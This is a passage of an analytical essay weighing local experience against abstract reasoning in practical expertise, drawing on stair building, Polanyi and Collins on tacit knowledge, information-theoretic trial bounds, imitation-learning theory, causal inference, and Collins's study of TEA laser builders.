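# Does Practical Expertise Depend More on Local Experience or on Abstract Reasoning?

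## The claim and how it could be tested

Practical expertise is the ability to do a particular kind of work well, such as framing a house, diagnosing a patient, running a machine tool or maintaining a large computer program. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether it depends mainly on mastering a trade's general principles and reasoning well from them, or on years of working with particular tools, places, materials and people. On the second view, this experience teaches experts things that general principles don't. The answer matters for how employers pick and train workers, and for what to expect of AI systems, many of which reason well about work they have never done.

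Building basement stairs is a convenient first case. Salvatier (2017), who spent much of his youth working on his father's buildings, describes the process in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*. The basic design is simple: two long parallel boards, a row of treads, and an angle bracket at each end of each tread. But the boards only look straight, because sawmills cut lumber wet and it warps as it dries. When the builder lines up a bracket with a pencil mark and screws it down, the screw goes in slightly crooked and pulls the bracket off the mark. Drilling a guide hole first prevents this, but a bracket that is already misplaced has to move about an inch, since a new screw follows the old hole. Screws longer than two inches come up through the tread and can injure someone's foot.

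Salvatier and his father once argued over where to cut the long boards. The son wanted to compute the angle using his trigonometry book, and the father wanted to hold the board in place and trace the line. Salvatier now thinks that a diagram would have helped them see the problem, but that computing the angle was probably a mistake, because the calculation left out the shape of the wood. We can estimate the size of the error. If a board of length L curves along its edge so that its middle sits a distance s out of line, its ends point away from the straight line by about 4s/L radians. For a sixteen-foot board with half an inch of curve, that is 0.6 of a degree, which leaves a gap of about an eighth of an inch across a board twelve inches wide. A builder can derive the formula without seeing the board, but has to measure the board to find s, unless they trace the cut instead.

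### Local detail and tacit knowledge

In Salvatier's story, a beginner could learn from a book that lumber warps as it dries, but not that one particular board curves by half an inch. *Local detail* means facts about one particular setting that general knowledge does not supply, such as the curve in that board, the drug that one patient tolerates badly, or the module in a codebase that breaks when somebody renames a file. *Interaction* means acting on a setting and observing what happens, as opposed to reading or thinking about it. *Abstract reasoning* means drawing conclusions from information one already has, without new observations. *Prior knowledge* is what a person or an AI model already knows on entering a setting, and *transfer* is using in one setting what was learned in another.

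Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, drew much the same line for whole economies. He argued that, given complete information about wants and means, "the problem which remains is purely one of logic". No planner has that information, because it is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities, and anyone who knows of a machine standing idle. He also asks readers to remember how much they had to learn in any occupation after finishing their theoretical training. Hayek appeals to common experience here and measured nothing. His argument shows that local detail exists and is worth money, but not how much of skilled work it explains. Unlike the staircase,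 his examples involve details that go out of date, as when the half-empty steamer sails, so people who rely on them must keep learning new ones.

Some of what experience teaches is also *tacit knowledge*, know-how that its holder uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, popularised the idea. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes the mechanism he had in mind. A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride, and the performance breaks down if the cyclist attends to the acts themselves. Recognition works in a similar way. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only on seeing a film of him walking about. Polanyi held that the lists of symptoms in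 medical textbooks are useless until the student has learned to apply them at the bedside. A teacher can give instructions, but the pupil has to work out by his own effort how to carry them out.

Polanyi conceded that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but he thought such studies were always incomplete because a person who has learned the separate acts must still find the knack of combining them. Even so, a cyclist's inability to say how cycling works does not show that nobody could find out and explain it.

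Tacit knowledge and local knowledge overlap but are not the same. The curve in the board is a local detail that anyone with a tape measure can describe. Knowing how to balance on a bicycle is tacit, but it applies to nearly every bicycle. A nurse's sense that one long-standing patient looks wrong this morning is probably both tacit and local.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort, *somatic* knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, and *collective* knowledge belongs to a society. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins explains that relational knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason. The expert may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins illustrates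 collective knowledge with baking. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what a society of bread-eaters will accept. He holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that they cannot spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee".

Collins adds that all three kinds feel alike to a learner who lacks them, and that they usually occur together, as they did among the laser builders he studied early in his career. This makes much everyday evidence ambiguous. An apprentice who fails with the manual but succeeds beside the master may have needed practice, or may have needed one sentence that nobody thought to write down. Collins thinks the kind of knowledge that is hardest to write down concerns other people and their standards, while science could in principle make knowledge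 of wood, screws and muscles explicit.

### Three versions of the claim

The statement that expertise depends on experience can mean at least three things:

(a) The learner must act in person.

(b) Somebody must have acted, but a record can pass the result on to others.

(c) Acting is merely the cheapest way to learn what one could also have learned by reading or working it out.

People who argue about expertise slide easily from one of these to another, and the evidence that would refute them differs.

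For any given task, (a) is false if somebody who has never acted on the setting performs as well as the people who have, using only records. Polanyi's gap between instruction and performance is a reason to expect this to be rare among people. But an engineer can copy a trained network from one robot to an identical one, and the second robot can then do what the first did without any practice of its own. Taken strictly, (a) is therefore false of software wherever the two settings match. How often they match remains an open question, since no two boards curve alike.

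Version (b) holds that somebody must have acted first, and that the record of what they learned is then enough for others. It is false if a good reasoner can derive the needed facts from general knowledge before anyone has tried, or if people with a full and accurate record still fail until they have practised. Stair building offers plenty of cases in its favour. Fine Homebuilding's *Installing Interior Stair Framing* warns builders to subtract the thickness of a tread from the bottom of the stringers, the long sloping boards. For a concrete floor, it recommends cutting off a further inch and a half and setting the stairs on a pad of pressure-treated wood, because stringers in contact with concrete soak up moisture and rot. A reader can follow this advice without ever having seen a stringer rot.

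Nor does the record have to consist of words. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that AI moved from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge, and did so once labelled pictures, voices and texts became plentiful. Nobody wrote down how to recognise a cat. People labelled a great many cats, and programs found the pattern. Polanyi's dictum is about what people can tell, and it leaves room for a record of examples to pass on what no one can tell. (Whether such a record exists for a given trade is of course a further question.)

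Version (c) fails if no amount of reading and reasoning can produce the needed fact, or if they can produce it with less effort than acting takes. A comment under *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether (c) holds. A mathematics teacher with almost no carpentry experience read Salvatier's account of the quarrel over the long boards and worked out a way to trace the cut. He suggested standing a short offcut with a square end upright on the floor beside the sloping board, and using it to carry the floor's line up to where the cut belongs. The idea looks sound, and if it is, he found by reasoning a method that the family had not found by struggling with a heavy board before the quarrel began. But he gave no sign of having tried it, and he had learned from Salvatier's account which problem to solve and that tracing would solve it. Because that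 account is a record of someone else's interaction, the episode fits (b) at least as well as (c).

### Comparing the two gains

A direct way to test the claim on a given task is to vary experience while holding reasoning fixed, then vary reasoning while holding experience fixed, and compare the gains. Suppose P(r, e) is the performance of someone with reasoning ability r and experience e in the setting. The gain from more experience, e′, is P(r, e′) − P(r, e), and the gain from greater reasoning ability, r′, is P(r′, e) − P(r, e). A task is an *interaction-limited task* if the gain from experience is larger.

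Suppose that novices of average reasoning ability build an acceptable staircase on 30 attempts in 100, that people of the same ability who have already built twenty staircases succeed on 80, and that novices of very high reasoning ability succeed on 45. Experience then adds 50 percentage points and reasoning adds 15, so the task is interaction-limited. If strong reasoners who have built twenty staircases succeed on 95 attempts in 100, reasoning adds the same 15 points for experienced builders as for novices. If they succeed on 81, reasoning adds only 1 point for experienced builders, which suggests that it was mostly a substitute for experience and becomes less useful as people gain experience.

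Experience and reasoning ability have no common unit, so twenty staircases' worth of experience can't be compared directly with a step from average to very high ability. A large enough difference in either will outweigh a small enough difference in the other. An investigator can reasonably compare the ranges that actually occur in a trade, such as from the newest to the most seasoned worker and from the weakest to the strongest reasoner, or compare increases that cost the same. Neither choice is neutral, so a finding that "experience matters more" means little until the reader knows which comparison was used.

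Experience and reasoning ability are also hard to separate in people. Someone who reasons well may learn more from each hour on the job, so some of the skill credited to experience may come from earlier reasoning. People who are bad at a trade also tend to leave it, so comparing veterans with beginners overstates how much experience helps. AI systems are easier to study because researchers can vary experience and reasoning ability separately, which they cannot do with people. They can give one copy of a model its notes from earlier attempts, withhold them from another copy, and then test a stronger model under the same conditions.

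Hours are an imperfect measure of experience, because people can handle a thing for a long time without noticing what matters about it. Salvatier gives the example of thermometers filled with brandy or another spirit. These were in common use, and natural philosophers even considered spirit as a standard fluid, until Jean-André De Luc's careful work in the eighteenth century showed how unevenly alcohol expands and how much its behaviour varies with its strength. Earlier users had plenty of experience with these thermometers, but De Luc had a better idea of what to check, and it seems unlikely that this came from experience alone.

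If neither gain is large, the cause of failure lies elsewhere. One possibility is slow reactions. An AI model that needs several seconds to choose a movement will not catch a falling cup, however much it knows about cups. To test this, researchers can slow the task down and see whether the failures stop. Another is weak perception. The agent may know what to do with a crooked bracket but not see that it is crooked, in which case an exact description of the scene should fix the failure. Poor hardware can also cause failure, even when the agent knows what to do and sees the scene correctly. Salvatier recommends clamping a guide to the board for the saw to follow, since someone who knows exactly where the line runs may still not cut along it freehand. To test a robot's hardware, a skilled person can operate the same arm by remote control. If that person also fails, more training for the robot's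 controller is unlikely to help.

A lack of short-term memory is the explanation most easily confused with a lack of experience. An agent that forgets which brackets it has already fastened will behave like a beginner even if it has built a hundred staircases. Notes kept during a single attempt address the forgetting, but the agent also gains experience if it can carry them into later attempts. If an experiment allows both at once, researchers cannot tell which helped.

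### Who holds what

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while their skill at physical work remained uneven. A lack of experience could explain this contrast, but so could each of the rival explanations, because a proof doesn't require quick reactions, eyesight or hands.

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) treat learning from the world as central. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI trained on human writing can become competent at most things people do but is unlikely to far surpass people. They imagine a system trained to imitate the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits. People moved beyond such explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. A system that cannot do the same, they write, "no matter how sophisticated,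 will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Their leading example of success is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), with a formal proving system to check its work. This counts as interaction, but whether a proof is valid follows from rules that the program's designers already had in full. A reasoner with unlimited time could therefore have worked out every answer without trying anything, and acting was just the quicker route, as in (c). AlphaProof is no evidence about facts like the curve of a board, which don't follow from any rules the builder has.

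The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Silver and Sutton that AI must learn from the world, but expect slower progress, mostly because they think experience is harder to gain. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player within hours by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance yields better data. For cars the loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so AI developers may have to repeat the loop sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Silver and Sutton think the transition to experience is imminent, and see "no shortage" of signals in the world for machines to learn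 from.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's cases can support both experience and abstract reasoning. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a useful warning has to come before that. The fault came to light only when hospitals used the tool. Yet someone could have found it beforehand by asking whether each input would be available at the moment of prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to show how hard such errors are to catch in complex models. That seems right, but the case does not show that only experience could have caught this one.

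The best-known statement of the opposite view is a story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), about a world of very intelligent people who receive a message in the flickering of the stars, one bit per second. The flickering stops after about four million bits, or a month and a half, and resumes ten years later. By then the physicists have largely worked out the geometry of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky argues that human beings use a tiny part of the information in what they observe, and writes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. More recent writers make a milder case. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* notes that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna and also works for string theory. It infers that if AI systems in a data centre devise a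 learning method that needs few examples there, the method would very likely need few in the outside world too. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* doubts this, and does not expect "a datacenter of geniuses" largely cut off from the economy to work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease.

Yudkowsky accepts that reasoning needs observation. He grants that one bit of evidence cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes at least log₂ N bits on average. He also grants that a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply to arguments like his, gives a minimal example. Someone told that a man has three siblings, that the first is male and that the second is female, cannot work out the sex of the third, however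 intelligent they are. Yudkowsky could accept this, since it is his own point about correlation. He claims that the limit on what can be inferred from evidence lies very far above anything people achieve, and he may well be right about the laws of physics, which leave traces in everything. Local detail leaves fewer traces. The curve in one board shows up in a photograph of that board and hardly anywhere else, and a builder may not learn how a screw will run in its grain until somebody has driven one.

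## What theory says must be learned by acting

Yudkowsky grants that even an ideal reasoner needs log₂ N bits. Dividing that figure by the most information one trial can supply gives a minimum number of trials for any learner.

### Counting trials

Let H be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after prior knowledge. If the learner gives possibility i the probability pᵢ, H is the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), which equals log₂ N when all N possibilities are equally likely. Let C be the most bits that one observation can supply. Since n observations supply at most nC bits, identifying the unknown takes at least H/C observations on average. For yes-or-no answers, C is 1. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) restates the classical result that any strategy then needs at least H questions on average, and that the best one needs fewer than H + 1.

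Suppose a machine has 1,024 settings, exactly one is correct, and the operator has no idea which. H is then 10 bits. If each trial shows whether the setting was too high or too low, the operator can try the middle of the range, discard half of it and repeat, which takes about 10 trials. An operator who starts at the lowest setting and works upward needs about 512 on average, so good reasoning saves some 500 trials. But most of that saving takes little reasoning, since an operator who picks at random from the settings not yet ruled out needs only about 13.

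Now suppose that the machine simply works or doesn't. A failed trial rules out one setting and gives no hint about the others, so anyone needs about 512 trials on average, and a genius does no better than a methodical beginner. The floor of 10 is still correct here, but it is much too low to be useful. A yes-or-no answer supplies a full bit only when both answers are equally likely, and the first trial on this machine has one chance in 1,024 of success, so its answer supplies about 0.011 bits on average. *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) cites a bound by Massey that covers such cases: the expected number of one-at-a-time guesses is at least 2 to the power H − 2. One more bit of uncertainty adds a single trial to a search by halves, but doubles the number of guesses. (Even here a learner can do worse than 512. Someone who forgets which settings have failed, and picks at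 random every time, needs 1,024.)

If the operator knows from similar machines that only 16 neighbouring settings are plausible, H falls to 4 bits. The search with informative feedback then takes 4 trials, a saving of 6, and the search without it takes about 8, a saving of about 504. General knowledge of machines is therefore most useful when the operator gains least from choosing trials cleverly.

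The shortlist of 16 settings also has to be right. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the correct setting is not among them. An operator who tries those 16 first, and learns only whether each one works, then needs about 60 trials on average instead of 8, because one time in ten the search continues through the other 1,008 settings. With better feedback, the same doubt adds few trials. H rises from 4 bits to about 5.1, and Dagan and colleagues prove that someone who can ask "is it below c?" and "is it c?" can always find the answer in at most H + 1 questions on average.

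Real trials can also mislead, as when a good setting fails because of a bad batch of material. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri, 2013) proves that with M equally likely candidates, the expected number of trials is at least roughly log₂ M divided by C, whatever the strategy, where C now allows for the noise. If an answer is wrong with probability p, then C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). When 11 answers in 100 are wrong, C is about half a bit, and the minimum expected number of trials for the 1,024 settings rises from 10 to about 20.

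Knowledge lowers H, and reasoning helps the learner choose better trials, but a minimum number of trials is still needed unless knowledge reduces H to zero. That can happen in mathematics, where the rules already determine the answer. It usually can't happen in an unfamiliar game, so it makes sense to judge an AI model there by how many actions it takes compared with a good player.

The floor supports experience less than it may seem to, because it counts observations, not actions. If the machine had a dial showing how far off each setting was, one trial would supply all 10 bits. A colleague who remembers the correct setting could supply them without any trial. The argument therefore shows that information has to come from the local situation somehow, but it does not establish version (a) of the claim, that the learner must act in person.

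### Copying an expert

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. A *policy* is a rule or trained network that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Copying an expert might let a learner skip its own trials, but the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to steer away from it.

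Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell calculated in 2010 how badly mistakes can compound when a learner imitates recordings of an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. A single mistake may lead the learner into situations that no recording covers, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps, so the extra loss can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 100, the largest loss the task allows, so it guarantees nothing about a policy that agrees with the expert 99 times in 100.

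*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction, so one error makes the following predictions wrong until another error cancels it. For a training error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes, while the training error rate alone would suggest one.

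Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act and be corrected. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the program trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert records what he or she would have done in each situation the policy reached. The program adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the authors' tests, which included steering in a kart-racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

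DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant. The recovery factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound in the example is about 1 plus the constant, compared with 100 for copying alone. The result assumes that the cost per step again lies between 0 and 1, that the measure of training error counts every wrong action in full, and that the expert is willing to judge situations the learner reached by mistake. The number of practice rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. ε is now the best policy's error in situations that the learners reached, which may be harder to keep at 0.01 than error on the expert's recordings.

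The recovery factor, u, is small for a driver who drifts a little, because the car can be back in the middle of the lane within seconds. It is larger for a carpenter who cuts a board too short, since the board is still short an hour later. In the worst case u is as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the guarantee for copying. Practice under correction is therefore most clearly useful where mistakes are easy to undo, yet people often cite dangerous trades, where mistakes are hard to undo, as proof that nothing can replace experience.

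Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that the case against recordings rested partly on a loose analysis of behaviour cloning, which is plain copying with no practice. They consider the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once during a run. This chance is the same whether one follows the expert's runs or the learner's, because the two are in the same situations until the first departure. The learner's extra loss is at most this chance multiplied by the greatest possible loss in a run. If one run in a hundred contains a departure and each step can add at most 1 to the loss, the extra loss on a 100-step task is at most 1. This is consistent with the T²ε bound, because an error rate of 1% per step is much worse than 1% per run. If the errors were independent, a 1% rate per step would produce at least one error in about 63% of 100-step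 runs.

Foster and colleagues add a proof that ordinary training can achieve a low error per run. The training must use the logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the policy gives less probability to the expert's actual choice. Developers already train language models with this loss. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's performance shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The researchers also construct a simple task, with mistakes that are easy to recover from, in which no method does better than this in general, even one that can practise and consult the expert. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations required can grow with the square of the task's length, and practice doesn't remove that growth either.

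These results depend on two conditions. The same network must handle every step, as is normal in modern systems, and it must be capable of reproducing the expert exactly. In the experiments, the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, so the second condition held by design. Longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or for an Atari game. The loss did grow with length when the task was to close a string of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings required a more complex expert. A network probably cannot reproduce a human expert exactly, especially one who uses sounds or smells that the recording leaves out.

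Foster and colleagues also identify cases where practice helps for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one construction, the expert's first move is very complicated, but a simple second move can correct any error in it. A learner who has only recordings must master the complicated move, whereas one who can practise may ignore it and learn the correction. In another, the expert follows one of two strategies, and a situation the expert never enters would immediately reveal which one. A learner who enters that situation on purpose finds out within a few attempts, but DAgger does not, because it never explores deliberately. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived, but people do something similar when they learn a program by pressing buttons that its regular users never touch.

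A more serious objection concerns movement. A learner can copy an expert's chess move exactly, but not the angle of an expert's wrist. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study tasks where actions vary smoothly and the learner does not know how the system responds to them. They prove that for some systems, the learner's error when it acts exceeds its error on recordings of the expert by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an error that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, so a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres.

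This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away if left alone. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert would keep his own system steady but upset the other's, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is facing. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Any smooth and predictable policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of a system like this, plain copying drifted steadily further off course. Sending no commands produced larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and by the end it did better than all the learned policies.

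Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid this problem in stable systems. A policy can commit to several movements at a time, or it can choose its movements with a diffusion model, a kind of generative network whose randomness varies with the situation. Both techniques are popular in robotics, and both reduced the drift in the simulation. Simple copying is also enough if the demonstrations are varied enough to include the expert recovering from a range of positions, which gives developers of robot training data a reason to record more than flawless performances. In unstable systems, no method that relies on ordinary demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

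Plain copying can work well outside the worst case, as it did in the experiments of Foster and colleagues on a walking figure with continuously varying joints. The impossibility proof also assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds. A learner who does know can in principle compute how to avoid the problem, though this might take a great deal of computation. General knowledge and abstract reasoning could then replace practice, if the learner knew the physics of the particular tool and material accurately enough.

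Filling in forms, entering commands, writing code and playing chess resemble the setting in which Foster and colleagues find recordings adequate, because the actions come from a fixed list and a learner can match them exactly. Keeping a car in its lane with an instructor in the passenger seat fits DAgger well. Sanding a curved surface or pushing a loaded trolley is closer to the stable systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, while balancing a broom or hovering a helicopter is closer to their unstable ones. Many jobs combine these settings. A surgeon, for example, chooses an operation from a fairly short list and then makes a cut whose depth varies continuously.

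### Watching and doing

Copying an expert is enough when the learner wants to do what the expert does. But often he wants to know what would happen if he did something else, and even unlimited recordings may not contain the answer. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) develops the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about seeing (what does this symptom suggest?), doing (will aspirin cure my headache?) and imagining (was it the aspirin that cured it?).

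They illustrate the difference with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others do. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else has it, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients who have it. Of 1,000 patients, 290 take the drug and 215 of them (74%) survive. Among the 710 who don't take it, 32% survive. Those two figures make the drug look beneficial, but if a health official gave it to everybody, only 25% of patients would survive, compared with 40% if she withheld it from everybody.

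In this instance better reasoning could have replaced the experiment. Suppose that the records include blood pressure, and that the reader knows that nothing else connected with survival affects who gets the drug. She can then compare patients with similar blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, all of the treated patients survive, compared with 70% of the untreated. Among the other patients, under 2% of the treated survive, compared with 31% of the untreated. Weighting the two groups by their size gives 25% and 40%, the correct survival rates with and without the drug. She can do this only because the doctors depart from their usual practice one time in ten. The more consistent experts are, the less an observer can learn from them about the alternatives. If these doctors had always followed their usual practice, the records would contain no untreated patients with high blood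 pressure to compare with the treated ones.

Her calculation also relied on knowing how the doctors choose, and the records could not have told her that. Bareinboim and colleagues show why with an even simpler case. Suppose that half of all patients take a treatment, and that half recover whether they take it or not. One explanation is that the treatment does nothing. Another is that there are four equally common types of patient:

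| Type of patient | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | If given the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Recovers |
| B | Yes | No | Does not recover |
| C | No | Yes | Recovers |
| D | No | No | Recovers |

Under the second explanation, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because type D patients, who now never take the treatment, would benefit from it. Both explanations predict exactly the same records, however many patients are included. A trial that assigned the treatment at random would soon distinguish the two explanations, since some type D patients would then receive it.

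The problem extends beyond this example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any causal model of the kind they study, another model produces the same observations but implies a different effect for some action. They stress that no amount of computing time or further passive data can determine which model is right. Added assumptions can, however, and much of their chapter explains how. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks, likewise treats the need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical association as part of what defines the subject.

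How much this favours experience depends on where the assumptions come from. If a mechanic knows from physics that heating a seized nut will expand it, she can predict the direction of the effect without experimenting on that nut. If she knows it because other mechanics have tried it, she is relying on a record of their actions, as in version (b). The theorem rules out only that she could have learned it just by observing nuts at varying temperatures, with no prior beliefs about what causes what.

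Acting also doesn't answer every causal question. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment makes no difference to the average patient, but one patient took it and died. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the doctor might still want to know whether this patient would have lived without it. No experiment can settle that, because nobody can treat the same patient again from the start. Tradespeople face such questions whenever a job goes wrong. A joiner whose joint has failed can build another with different glue, but he can't rebuild the failed one with the same wood in the same conditions. He needs some theory of how joints fail to decide what to learn from the failure. Without a reasonable theory, he can learn the wrong lesson from experience, and repeating the job may not correct it.

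### What nobody has measured

None of these results includes a measurement of H for any real job, and a purely theoretical argument probably could not supply one. H is the uncertainty that remains after a person's prior knowledge, so it differs between people. It also depends on the precision the job requires. If a long board may be out of line by up to an inch in either direction, and the builder needs to know the amount to the nearest sixteenth of an inch, there are about 32 possibilities, or 5 bits, which one tape measure reading supplies.

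Other jobs may involve far more. Suppose a maintenance technician has to learn the quirks of 200 machines, each of which has one of 16 equally likely quirks. If the quirks are unrelated, H is 800 bits, and a technician who sees four faults a day and learns at most one bit from each needs at least 200 working days. But if the quirks all follow from a few facts about how the factory was built, amounting to 20 bits, the minimum is five days, and a technician who reasons well enough to notice the pattern might come close to it. The minimum therefore depends on how well one local detail predicts another. This has to be found out factory by factory, since the two factories could look identical to a visitor and have just as many quirks.

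The other quantities are just as uncertain. An experienced technician may learn much more than one bit from the sound of a failing bearing, while a novice hears only noise, so C can differ between two people at the same machine. I know of no trade for which anyone has tabulated recovery factors. A predecessor's list of quirks could also change the figures completely, since 200 entries take an afternoon to read. We can't tell from the mathematics how often such lists exist, how accurate they are, or whether a newcomer could repair the machines after reading one.

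## Cases in which written instructions were not enough

In the early 1970s, physicists who wanted to build a new kind of laser had papers by people who had already built one, which were something like the technician's list of quirks. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the laser and how much the papers helped.

### The TEA laser

The "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser, or TEA laser, runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Earlier gas lasers needed much thinner gas. A laser needs an even discharge, but a current passing through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. The inventors, at a Canadian government laboratory, used pulses too short for an arc to form and kept the voltage manageable by sending the current across the laser instead of along it. They announced the device early in 1970. It cost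 between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique had originated. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed. Even laboratories that had visited a successful builder often failed at first and had to go back. One group outside his sample built what looked to them like an exact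 copy of a working laser, but gave up when it didn't work and they couldn't find out why.

Authors left some details out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept secrets effectively because the visitors didn't know what to ask.

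Other details were missing because nobody had realized they mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance (resistance to changes in current), which builders at the time thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist spotted this only because of his earlier experience. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives a similar example. A lead connects a big, heavy capacitor to the laser's top electrode, and a longer lead has more inductance. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which doesn't show the distances between parts, put the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed.

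Any of these physicists could have worked out why a long lead is harmful. The time such a circuit takes to discharge grows roughly with the square root of its inductance, so quadrupling the inductance roughly doubles the pulse length, which gives an arc more time to form. The calculation takes a minute, but they had no reason to suspect the lead, which a successful builder could have warned them about in one sentence.

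It is less clear that a successful builder could have written that sentence. Collins later explained that early builders copied short leads from existing designs without knowing why they worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that in that case nobody had any knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise, and its length was just a feature of what they copied. The objection seems right. Some of what people call tacit knowledge is a property of the apparatus, and a photograph could pass it on even if the photographer had never thought about it. (Language models may pick up unstated details from skilled workers' records in much the same way.)

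Instructions can also mislead by seeming to require too much precision. One laboratory gave others a set of equations for the curved electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing the discovery that less precise electrodes worked would have saved about six months and £2,000.

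The study describes little, if anything, that people could have learned only by hand. A developer of the more advanced version spoke of "black art" in fitting the parts together, but he also had four mutually contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Each missing detail that Collins identifies would fit in a sentence or two. This suggests version (b) of the claim, that somebody had to experiment but a good enough record could then have served everyone else. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from an unusually full journal article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a cutting tool. Its first step was to telephone the authors to check the tolerances. The attempt would test whether a full record was enough, but Collins did not yet know how it would end.

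### The sapphire measurements

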